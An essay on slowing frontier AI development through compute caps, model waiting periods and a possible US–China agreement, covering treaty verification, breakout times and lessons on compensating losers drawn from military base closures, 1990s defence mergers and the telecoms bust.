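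It is also unclear how much a cap would slow research. Barnett doubts that compute caps would be enough on their own, and a cap would do little to stop researchers from finding improvements that need few chips. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one, so a company can lose much of its compute and fall behind less than one might expect. For example, if a company's research compute normally triples every year, a cap that cuts it by two-thirds returns it to the level of a year earlier. If the cap is a fixed share of the company's chips, research compute then resumes its growth and the company stays about a year behind, whereas under a cap set at a fixed amount it falls further behind every year. A law that capped only the share would therefore slow research much less than its supporters might hope.

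Thresholds may suit people who doubt that severe danger is close, because they would impose little burden until a model approached them. IFP takes roughly this view. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, its researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest defining when automated AI research would pose severe risks, and acting only if companies pass that point. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm, especially if governments regulated badly. Their disagreement with the AI Futures Project is partly about how much warning anyone will get. If capability could jump within weeks, as advocates of caps fear, a regulator watching a threshold might have too little time to act.

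### Moving chips from research to users

The simplest cap would allow no frontier research. The first of four options in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on running models they have already trained (inference). Fist and colleagues want a milder version that would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

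Companies would lose less money this way than by leaving chips idle, but a complete ban on research would still be a large change. Anthropic used at most 27% of its compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026, so it and its rivals would suddenly have a lot of capacity to sell.

Companies could keep building data centres under a limit on frontier development. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that existing models could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, but that the full benefits would require more data centres. Suppliers would keep their orders, but companies might have far more chips when the limit ended than when it began. They could then switch those chips back to research and quickly make up some of the lost progress.

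### What would a wait of 60 to 90 days delay?

A regulator that imposed a waiting period would have to decide when it began. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting it when a developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of a model's weights. For a set number of days afterwards, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90, and the auditor could make an exception in an emergency, for example if the developer needed the new model to counter a harmful one.

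Developers might try to avoid the wait by improving their models in many small steps. The proposal would therefore compare each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so small gains would eventually add up to a model that must wait. Developers could keep training a version while they waited. The proposal rejects a ban on further training because a ban would give them a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and because better algorithms would pile up for later use.

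Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same AI Futures Project model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait, like the one Anthropic adopted voluntarily, would postpone it by 37 days.

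The total delay can be longer than a single wait because, as with Anthropic's 14-day rule, time is lost with every new model. If each model would double the speed of research, a 60-day wait would set research back 30 days each time, or 120 days after four models. The loss is smaller when the previous model is only slightly worse.

Amodei has called the waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. Their result does not independently confirm Lifland's, since both come from the same model. A real rule would probably cover fewer models than Lifland assumed and gain less time. If AI speeds up research less than the model predicts, the wait would delay progress less but also be less needed.

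A longer wait would have a greater benefit. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies doing AI research use only models trained at least nine months earlier. But a company that obeyed while a foreign rival did not would fall much further behind than it would with a shorter wait.

Delaying a model's public release need not slow its developer's progress, because a company that tests a finished model for six months before selling it can still use the model to build the next one. ChinaTalk argues that such a delay could help the United States keep its lead, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to learn from. A law that delayed only sales could therefore please officials who worry about China while barely slowing the research race.

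### What Congress might pass

Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If they all voted for an AI law, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually required in the Senate. Overriding a veto from Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. 80,000 Hours thinks 60 votes may be possible but an override would be hard without weakening the law.

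A security requirement might have a better chance of passing. Members of both parties dislike the possibility that China is stealing the weights of American models, and Congress could make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. A politician could vote for that to keep American technology from China without accepting any argument about superintelligence. Companies that fell short would have to pause training until they fixed their security, but the requirement wouldn't limit how fast the others could go.

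### Methods, skills and copied models

No law can make people forget how to build AI. Papers describing training methods are already public, and researchers would keep their skills if their laboratories closed. *If Anyone Builds It* puts the number of people able to improve frontier algorithms in the hundreds or low thousands, but acknowledges that more cautious estimates are much higher. Governments could ban certain experiments and require a licence to publish some research. That would discourage most scientists and slow new discoveries, but existing discoveries would remain available.

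Models are just as hard to withdraw once developers have released their weights. 80,000 Hours reports that most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their best models. A copy fits on an ordinary disk, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A government could order a company to stop offering a model through its own data centres, but could not find every downloaded copy.

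These leftovers would matter more over time if algorithms kept improving. If Anyone Builds It argues that governments could find every relevant data centre as long as training a frontier model takes more than 100,000 chips. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, training a model as capable as today's best would take only about 3,700 of the same chips after three years. Scrapping large data centres would then no longer keep today's capabilities out of reach, although it would still make more advanced models harder to build.

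Chip factories are harder to replace than data centres, and knowing how to train a model does not help anyone make chips. A country that kept its researchers and its copied models but lost access to new chips could go on using and improving what it had for some years. It would have to restore the supply chain to build much larger systems.

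## Could the United States and China agree to cut back, and check it?

A US law would not stop Chinese developers, so people who want a slowdown lasting years generally want an agreement with China too. The two governments began talking about AI in 2026. They have discussed accidents and military uses, but neither has offered to limit its own build-up.

### What each government has said and done

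Trump and Xi had "constructive exchanges" on AI when Trump visited China in May, and Beijing then confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference doesn't matter for a hotline, but the two sides would have to settle it before agreeing to ban superintelligence.

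Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said on 10 November that he also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). When the presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve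 humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But no written statement from the talks includes this agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

Trump's own position is unclear. He told Fox News that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but at the Shenzhen summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

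Meanwhile the dispute over chips got worse. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a company based in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing power. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so the Treasury tightened the controls while leading the talks with China.

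China called the rule economic coercion that suppresses its high-tech industries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What makes a bargain difficult

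The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, and their best models are several months ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks this combination makes talks harder, because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. A freeze today would preserve the American advantage, while China may be able to negotiate from a stronger position if it waits.

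Export controls help keep the two countries' chip stocks unequal. Bessent defends the American lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, while Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back. Both can be right, because controls that keep chips from China's army also keep them from its hospitals.

In principle, Washington could relax its chip export controls in return for Chinese limits on AI research. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence, and Bessent says there have been few orders because China is developing its own chips. If so, offering more H200s would gain Washington little. More advanced chips would be a better offer, but Trump has suggested that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years anyway, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Chinese negotiators have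 little reason to limit research in return for chips they already expect to get.

China has leverage of its own. It has suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and could bring it back.

A deal between the two countries would also depend on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea because of their roles in the chip supply chain. Inspectors would need access to Taiwanese factories, but Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory and would probably object to Taiwan signing as a separate state. Data centres could also move to other countries. The November rule requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where American officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted to China. The Commerce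 Department may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Under a deal, the United States and China could jointly use similar rules to stop anyone from moving forbidden work abroad.

### Equal limits, fixed ratios and equal cuts

Suppose the United States has 160 units of compute and China has 10, which matches the estimate for their leading developers.

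| Rule | United States keeps | China keeps | United States removes | China removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limit of 10 units | 10 | 10 | 150 | 0 |
| Fixed ratio of 5:3, with China at 10 | 17 | 10 | 143 | 0 |
| Fixed ratio of 4:1, with China at 10 | 40 | 10 | 120 | 0 |
| Equal cut of 50% | 80 | 5 | 80 | 5 |

An equal limit on compute would require the United States to scrap 94% of what it has and China to scrap nothing. No American government is likely to accept that while it sees its lead as a defence.

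Cutting both sides by half would preserve the United States' 16-to-1 advantage, though it sounds fairer because the United States would remove 16 times as much as China. If training a frontier model requires eight units, China could no longer train any such models, while the United States could train ten at once. China already refuses to join nuclear reduction talks on similar grounds, so it would probably reject this proposal too.

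A fixed ratio lets the negotiators choose something in between. But the 5:3 ratio that the United States and Japan accepted in 1922 was close to their existing naval strengths, and a ratio chosen the same way here would be 16:1 in the United States' favor. A much more equal ratio would require the United States to give up a lead it could keep by doing nothing.

The two governments could avoid most of this argument by limiting how much compute each uses for research rather than how much it owns. If each could use at most five units for frontier research, the United States could keep using its other 155 to serve customers, and China its other five. Neither would have to scrap anything. Both would face the same limit, but the United States would have far more compute to switch back to research if the agreement failed.

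### A ban on large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders also started the If Anyone Builds It campaign. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 took, and post-training of more than 10²³. The coalition would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing models.

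Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a declared and monitored facility. This limit follows from the limit on training, though it looks extremely strict. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 chips would need about five years to do 10²⁴ calculations, while 1,000 would need only a month. An international body would track chips from the factory, monitor their use and inspect suspicious sites at short notice.

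Enforcement would begin with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or attack facilities, including those of countries that had not joined. That threat might deter a small state, but it is much less believable between the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons. If one of them cheated, the other would be more likely to resume its own research than to bomb a data centre.

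A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but would have to help show that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards, mainly by giving up or disabling its large chip clusters. A government that left to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to cooperate. Japan only had to give two years' notice to leave the 1922 naval treaty, and it kept its ships.

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, although new training methods could weaken it. They also acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

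### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario in *AI 2040* that it recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor reports that the plan involves a temporary pause in frontier research.

Capability then rises in stages. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) summarises a timetable in which AI advances quickly in the early 2030s, then pauses mid-decade with models as capable as human geniuses so that researchers can work on alignment. After the pause, companies put millions of these models to work. The joint regulator would track 98.5% of AI chips, mainly through audited data centres known as whitesites, and each government could check the other without having to trust it. Plan A relies on this monitoring to deter defection, and loosens its limits as the stages pass.

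Plan A might attract more support than the draft treaty because companies would still get better models. But it would be harder to police, because its inspectors would have to follow the work of a huge, growing industry, while the draft treaty's would look mainly for forbidden clusters and training runs. The summary estimates that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and assumes that governments have about ten years before people can build powerful computing systems that nobody can track.

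Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can detect a violation but cannot give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. He also disputes that the system would remove the need for trust, because each side would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. He is right that verification cannot create a shared interest. It can still help two governments that already want restraint but fear the other will cheat.

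Both proposals also need a good way to decide when limits should end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) finds that the right conditions remain unclear. A fixed date would let companies stockpile chips for the day the race resumed. A safety test would avoid that, but the government that was ahead would have an interest in declaring the test passed, and the other would have an interest in disagreeing.

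### How inspectors could check

Inspectors could combine four methods, because each has different blind spots.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | What exists in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How many chips factories made and who received them | Smuggled chips and undeclared production | Company and export records, but no joint register |
| Power use | Large sites and whether they are running | Small or disguised sites, and the purpose of the work | Satellites and electricity meters |
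| Site visits | Serial numbers, wiring and idle equipment | Undeclared sites and past computations | Long practice with nuclear weapons, none between these countries for AI |
| Checks on workloads | Whether declared chips did the declared work | Work on hidden chips and research disguised as customer use | Some basic tools, but mostly designs and prototypes |

Counting chips would mean starting with factory output and tracing each chip to its owner. This is practical because few factories make them, but existing chips are a problem because nobody registered them for a treaty. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, tracking 98.5% would leave 300,000 unaccounted for. Export controls may also make counting harder in the long run by pushing China to make its own chips, which would not appear in Taiwanese records.

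Power use could help reveal the missing chips. All 300,000 in one place would use as much electricity as about 300,000 American homes, and satellites could spot the substations and cooling equipment. The owner could instead spread them over 1,000 buildings, but getting them to work together on one model would then be much harder. A single group of 1,000 chips would be easier to hide. It could reach the draft treaty's training limit in a month, but would need about eight years for a run 100 times larger, a size that several developers had exceeded by 2025.

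On a visit, inspectors could compare serial numbers with the register and check how the chips are connected, but they would learn little about what the chips had been doing. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical trace, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explain in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Companies would also worry about the theft of model weights, which are easy to carry away, as Tirpitz worried about the theft of his ship designs.

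Checks on workloads could show whether the chips were doing permitted work. In one version, a company keeps a sealed record of its computations and an inspector reruns random samples. If 1% of the recorded work is false, 300 samples have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. This method works only if the company cannot run anything outside the record.

Another method is to build the rules into the hardware. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe a secure processor that would monitor the data going in and out of a chip and block forbidden work, such as joining too large a training run. The processor would not have to send the data to a foreign inspector, and it would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. Ammann, who helped design the system, thinks it is feasible. Even if she is right, manufacturers would have to build the processor into new chips or owners would have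 to add it to old ones. Cryptographic proofs could reveal even less to inspectors, but they need too much computing power for most AI work.

Inspectors have no easy way to tell whether chips are being used for research or to serve customers. During reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers for software to score, and on the chips this looks much like answering customers. An inspector would need to see where the answers went and whether the company used them to change the model. A complete shutdown is much easier to verify, because electricity meters and seals can show that chips are off.

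*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative inventions, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. That seems plausible for limits on large sites and very large training runs, but less so for limits on small experiments or new algorithms, which leave inspectors far less to find.

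### How quickly could a side break out?

Breakout means a fast return to forbidden activity, and the time it takes determines how much warning the other side gets. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 300 unit-months of compute, or 100 units running for three months. If the United States has moved its 160 units from research to serving customers, it could move them all back within days and finish the model in just under two months. If inspectors visited once a month, China might have only a few weeks to respond.

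If the United States had instead destroyed 150 of its units, it would start with ten. With factories supplying 40 new units a year, it would need nearly four years to get back to 160. It could train the dangerous model sooner by using the new chips as they arrived, but that would still take about 11 months. The extra nine months would give the other side time to protest, impose sanctions or restart its own programme.

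China's ten units could finish the same model in 30 months if it moved them back to research and got no new ones. Under an equal limit on research, the United States could therefore break out about 16 times faster. China might demand that the United States destroy some chips or put them in sealed storage, and the United States would refuse unless it trusted the limits on China. Moving chips to customers is cheaper for companies and easier for politicians to defend, but it gives much less security than destroying or storing them.

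These figures depend on knowing how much compute a dangerous model needs. Nuclear inspectors can estimate how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nobody can predict improvements in AI as accurately. If researchers secretly found a method three times as efficient, the 11 months would shrink to about five. Limits on chips therefore give less warning each year unless governments tighten them or also slow research into algorithms.

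### Would an agreement bind only the honest side?

Vice President Vance has said he does not know whether the United States would pause if AI became too dangerous, because China might not pause too. His worry has a strong precedent. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it but secretly built a huge programme, even though the United States had already abandoned its own. Inspections do not guarantee a quick response. Washington accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 but did not leave until 2019, a very long delay by the standards of AI.

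The United States is also easier to watch than China. Employees of American companies talk to reporters, shareholders can sue and politicians hold hearings. A secret Chinese programme would probably stay secret for longer, so the United States would need more intrusive inspections in China than China would need in the United States.

The objection is decisive against an agreement based only on promises. It is weaker against limits on large clusters, because a government that cheated would have to hide the chips, the electricity and the staff, and a small violation would bring only a small advantage. It would also share the danger from AI. A government that fears this danger enough would prefer to hold back as long as its rival does too (an assurance game), so it mainly needs evidence that its rival is holding back. A government that considers the danger remote would still cheat if it could.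 The outcome therefore depends partly on whether the two governments fear AI itself as well as each other, and their statements about human control are too vague to show whether they do.

### How much time would a domestic slowdown buy?

The AI Futures Project wants an agreement because the American lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary.

The arithmetic supports him, if his estimate of the time needed is right. Suppose the United States leads by nine months and China continues at its present speed. If American developers stop completely, China catches up in nine months. If they work at half speed, China catches up in 18 months, during which the Americans make nine months of progress. They gain nine months either way. The gain would be larger if Chinese developers slowed down because they had fewer new American models to learn from. At three-quarters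 of its present speed, China would need a year to catch up if the Americans stopped.

Lifland thinks a year would be far too little, but Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If Amodei is right, a domestic slowdown might provide much of the time needed, particularly if American companies also protected their models from theft and copying. The case for a treaty therefore depends on how long alignment research will take, and nobody has good evidence on that.

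Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race, while the government tried to slow China down. China might not follow an American pause, just as the Americans carried on building battleships after the First World War when Britain stopped. But a pause in research would leave American chips in place, so the United States would keep most of its bargaining power.

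If verification takes one to two years to develop, a nine-month lead could run out before inspectors were ready, and negotiators would have to rely at first on crude measures such as shutting down large sites. IFP, which is less convinced that a slowdown will be necessary, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now. Neither government would have to decide in advance to slow down, and starting early would reduce how long an American pause had to last while verification was being developed.

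## Who would bear the losses, and would a market crash do the work?

A slowdown would cost some people money even if both governments wanted it, and those people would probably fight it harder than everyone else would support it. The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A small group with a lot at stake has good reason to organise, while each member of a large group may gain too little to bother.

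Suppose closing a military base saves taxpayers $130 million a year and eliminates 1,000 jobs that each paid $60,000 a year. The country saves more than twice what the workers lose. But the saving is only about $1 a year for each of 130 million American households, and few of them will hear of the base. The workers and their local politicians will campaign to keep it open.

The imbalance is probably worse for AI. The main benefit of a cutback would be avoiding a catastrophe, so nobody could identify the people it had saved. The losses would show up quickly in cancelled orders and lower share prices.

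The United States faced a milder version of this problem when it cut its forces at the end of the Cold War. It decided on base closures as a single list, and it paid part of the cost of mergers between arms makers.

### One list of bases, one decision

After large closures in the 1960s and 1970s, Congress passed a law in 1977 requiring long studies before the Pentagon could close a major base. Opponents could challenge the studies in court. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), the Pentagon closed almost no domestic bases from 1976 to 1988.

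In 1988 Congress created a procedure called base realignment and closure (BRAC). The Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* describes how it came to work. The defence secretary draws up a list of bases to close or shrink, using published criteria. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checks the data. An independent commission holds hearings, visits bases and can change the list. The president either accepts the whole list or sends it back. If he accepts it, the closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution within 45 days rejecting all of them.

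This makes logrolling much harder. Members of Congress can normally protect one another's bases one at a time. Under BRAC, a member who wants to save one base has to persuade both chambers to keep every base on the list, and most members have no base on it. The president can also veto a resolution rejecting the list. Members can still vote against the closures to please voters at home, knowing that the closures will probably go ahead anyway.

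Local politicians lobbied the commissions instead, and sometimes won. In 2005 Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison helped save a repair depot in Texas that employed thousands. But earlier commissions had approved about 85% of the Pentagon's recommendations, according to PBS (2005).

The first four rounds of base closures, from 1988 to 1995, closed 97 major bases and cut the Pentagon's domestic infrastructure by about a fifth. GAO's *Military Base Closures* (2005) puts the net savings at $28.9 billion by 2003 and about $7 billion a year after that, but cautions that these figures are rough and exclude $1.9 billion in redevelopment aid. A fifth round followed in 2005, and Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Base Instincts* (2025) estimates that all five now save $13.8 billion a year. The 2005 commission thought the Pentagon had "vastly overestimated" the savings from the fifth round.

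Most towns recovered. By late 2003, new jobs had replaced almost 72% of the civilian defence jobs lost on the bases, though they did not necessarily go to the same people. Of the 62 communities GAO studied, 69% had unemployment at or below the national average. This does not show that the closures were harmless, because the communities might have done better if their bases had stayed open. *Measuring the Economic Effects of Military Base Closures* (Hooker and Knetter, 1999) offers better evidence. It found that in closures from 1971 to 1994, counties mostly lost only the jobs the military moved away, with little effect on average income.

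Some communities fare much worse than the average, however. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* (2011) warns that closures may do more damage in places already in decline. GAO found that unemployment in 21 communities that lost bases in the 2005 round ranged from 6.1% to 16.8%, when the national average was 8.9%.

Communities also got land cheaply or free if they used it to create jobs. The Pentagon had expected land sales after the first four rounds to raise $4.7 billion, but they raised about $595 million, mainly because the government decided to help communities instead. If that forecast was realistic, the cheap land cost the government more than the redevelopment aid did.

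The procedure protects closures from local pressure only after Congress has agreed to start a round. The Pentagon asked for another round every year from 2013 to 2017, but Congress has not authorised one since 2005.

### Paying defence companies to merge

At a 1993 dinner later known as the Last Supper, the defence secretary, Les Aspin, and his deputy, William Perry, warned arms makers that budgets would keep falling and urged them to merge. Perry later said the Pentagon expected some companies to go out of business and would "stand by and watch it happen", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry*.

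In July 1993 the Pentagon began letting merged companies charge it for part of the cost of closing plants, moving equipment and laying off workers. An important premise, according to GAO's *Restructuring Savings* (1997), was that companies would restructure sooner if taxpayers reimbursed them. Critics called the payments "payoffs for layoffs". The Pentagon did not announce the change, and *Merger Mania* (Korb 1996) recounts that Congress found out by accident nine months later. Congress then required the Pentagon to certify that it expected each merger to save it more than it paid. For mergers after September 1996, the expected savings had to be at least twice the payments, unless the merger preserved a critical capability.

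GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) covers seven mergers and acquisitions. The Pentagon expected them to cost it $856 million and save it $4.1 billion. By the end of 1997 it had paid about $315 million and claimed savings of $2.5 billion. But neither GAO nor the companies could determine how much a merger had lowered the price of any weapon. Some of the claimed savings were also overstated. Lockheed Martin credited its merger with cutting 1,153 support jobs at one division, although Lockheed had forecast 849 job cuts there before the merger.

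Workers got little of the money. GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1998) reports that the seven combinations had cut about 18,000 jobs and spent $1.2 billion on restructuring. Of that, $115 million, or about $6,500 per job cut, went to severance pay and other help for laid-off workers. Workers from General Dynamics, Northrop and Vought got no severance pay because those companies had not offered it before the mergers.

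Harvey Sapolsky and Eugene Gholz argued in *Eliminating Excess Defense Production* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997) that the policy failed politically because the government paid the companies, so workers and local officials still had reason to fight closures. But it gave its own civilian defence staff $25,000 to leave. Sapolsky and Gholz proposed that the government buy out surplus companies, their workers and the surrounding communities. They expected the buyouts to cost no more than keeping the plants open, and the government would pay only once.

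They also found that mergers had removed little capacity. Lockheed Martin still had aircraft production lines in California, Texas and Georgia, and all nine plants where Northrop, Grumman and Vought had made aircraft structures were still open. Korb feared that the merged companies would be too powerful to control. After buying Loral, Lockheed Martin employed 200,000 people, had facilities in nearly every state and controlled 40% of the Pentagon's procurement budget.

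The mergers probably did not create this political influence, though. Members of Congress protect plants in their districts whoever owns them. Defense News' *Political Choices Shape Industry, Not Mergers* (2015) argues that no merger policy could remove contractors' influence, and that Congress does not always give in to it. In *Defense Monopoly*, Sapolsky and Gholz likewise blame the companies' political leverage rather than their size.

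The payments may not have been needed either. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) cites research suggesting that the industry would have consolidated without the Pentagon's encouragement, as other industries did in the 1990s. The government therefore probably paid for some mergers that would have happened anyway. It also did not require companies to close plants in order to be paid.

### What could governments copy for AI?

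Any lesson for AI is an inference, because the government owned the bases and was the arms makers' main customer. Closing bases also saved the government money, which could pay for cleaning up the land and helping the towns. If private companies stopped building data centres, the government would save little and might lose tax revenue, so compensation would have to come from taxpayers or a charge on the industry.

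Congress could still copy the single decision it used to close military bases. An independent commission might list the data centres that had to stop frontier research or close, and the list would take effect unless Congress rejected all of it. This would make it harder for each company to win its own exemption. But the Pentagon wanted to close bases and drew up the lists itself, and no American agency has a similar interest in closing data centres. Private owners could also sue for compensation.

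Full compensation looks unaffordable. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, hundreds of times the redevelopment aid for the first four rounds of base closures. Investors also knew they were taking a risk. Helping workers and towns would cost much less and give local politicians less reason to side with the companies.

| Who would lose | Possible remedy | Origin of the idea |
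|---|---|---|
| Workers and towns | Direct payments and redevelopment grants | Sapolsky and Gholz proposed a buyout for the arms industry; applying it to AI is inference |
| AI developers | Incentives to move compute to safety work or serving users | IFP has proposed this for AI |
| Owners of chips that the government wants out of use | Public purchase, with payment only after removal | Inference from the defence mergers |
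| Other electricity customers | Minimum payments by data centres | Already in force in parts of Ohio |
| Lenders and shareholders | None, unless their losses threaten the financial system | Inference |

A promise to buy chips could make the build-up worse, because companies might order more in the hope of selling them to the government. The government could avoid this by paying only for chips ordered before it announced the scheme.

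The government could also pay much less if owners kept their chips but stopped using them for research. Suppose a company's chips are worth $60 billion if it can use them for any purpose, and $45 billion if it can use them only to serve customers. Compensating the owner for a ban on research would cost the government $15 billion, while buying the chips would cost $60 billion. The ban would be easier to reverse, but a government that cannot afford the purchase may have to accept that risk.

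### Lenders, contracts and power plants

Data-centre contracts would determine who bore losses first. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* reports that some customers can end their contracts if a site is more than three months late, and others after 180 days. In September 2026 Oracle issued a force-majeure notice, which invokes events outside a company's control, so that it could defer payments if a huge data centre in New Mexico was delayed.

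These clauses were meant for ordinary delays, but a moratorium on construction could trigger them too. The builder and its lenders would then bear the loss instead of the customer. A limit on research would not delay any buildings, so customers would find it harder to use the clauses. Lenders therefore have a reason to prefer limits on research to limits on construction.

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, leases buildings for 15 years or more but rents the capacity to customers for shorter periods, so it could still owe rent after those customers leave. It had $72 billion in liabilities, and in October bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that it would default, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*. Almost every major mutual fund company, insurer and private equity firm has bought AI debt, so ordinary savers would share the losses.

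Lenders already worry about stranded assets, which lose most of their value before their owners recover the cost. Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026) reports that loans for buying chips have been affected most, because investors fear that the debt will outlast the technology. The head of Ares Management, an investment firm, said he did not know how to estimate the chips' loss of value, and stayed out. Another firm, KKR, avoids remote data centres because they would be hard to reuse once a lease ended.

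A power plant is easier to reuse if other customers need electricity. If they don't, somebody still has to pay for the plant. Suppose a utility spends $3 billion on a plant for one data centre and plans to recover the cost evenly over 30 years. If the data centre closes after five years, $2.5 billion is still unrecovered. Splitting that among two million households would cost each one $1,250.

In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a rule to reduce this risk for customers of AEP Ohio, a large utility. For up to 12 years, new large data centres must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they have reserved, even if they use less. In the example, such a rule would leave households with much less to pay, as long as the data centre's owner could still pay.

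### What the telecoms bust left behind

Some people expect investors to end the AI race without help from governments. The telecoms bust after 2000 is a good test of this idea because it also followed a huge, debt-financed build-up.

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. WorldCom, one of the largest, spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling roughly once a year. WorldCom and Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide cable network, went bankrupt in 2002. Telecoms shares lost around $2 trillion in value, and hundreds of thousands of people lost their jobs.

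The bust ended the spending boom, but the cables stayed in the ground and capacity did not fall. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million, a tiny fraction of what the network had cost to build. WorldCom left bankruptcy in 2004 with about $6 billion of debt instead of $41 billion. Owners with so little debt could charge much less, and the glut of unused cable forced them to. New construction slumped, but prices on some routes fell by 90% or more and traffic kept growing.

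The same could happen with AI chips, at least for a while. Suppose a company pays $10 billion for chips that last five years, or $2 billion a year. It goes bankrupt after two years, and a rival buys the chips for $1.5 billion, or $500 million for each of the three remaining years. The rival could then train the same models for a quarter of the original chip cost, though electricity would cost as much as before.

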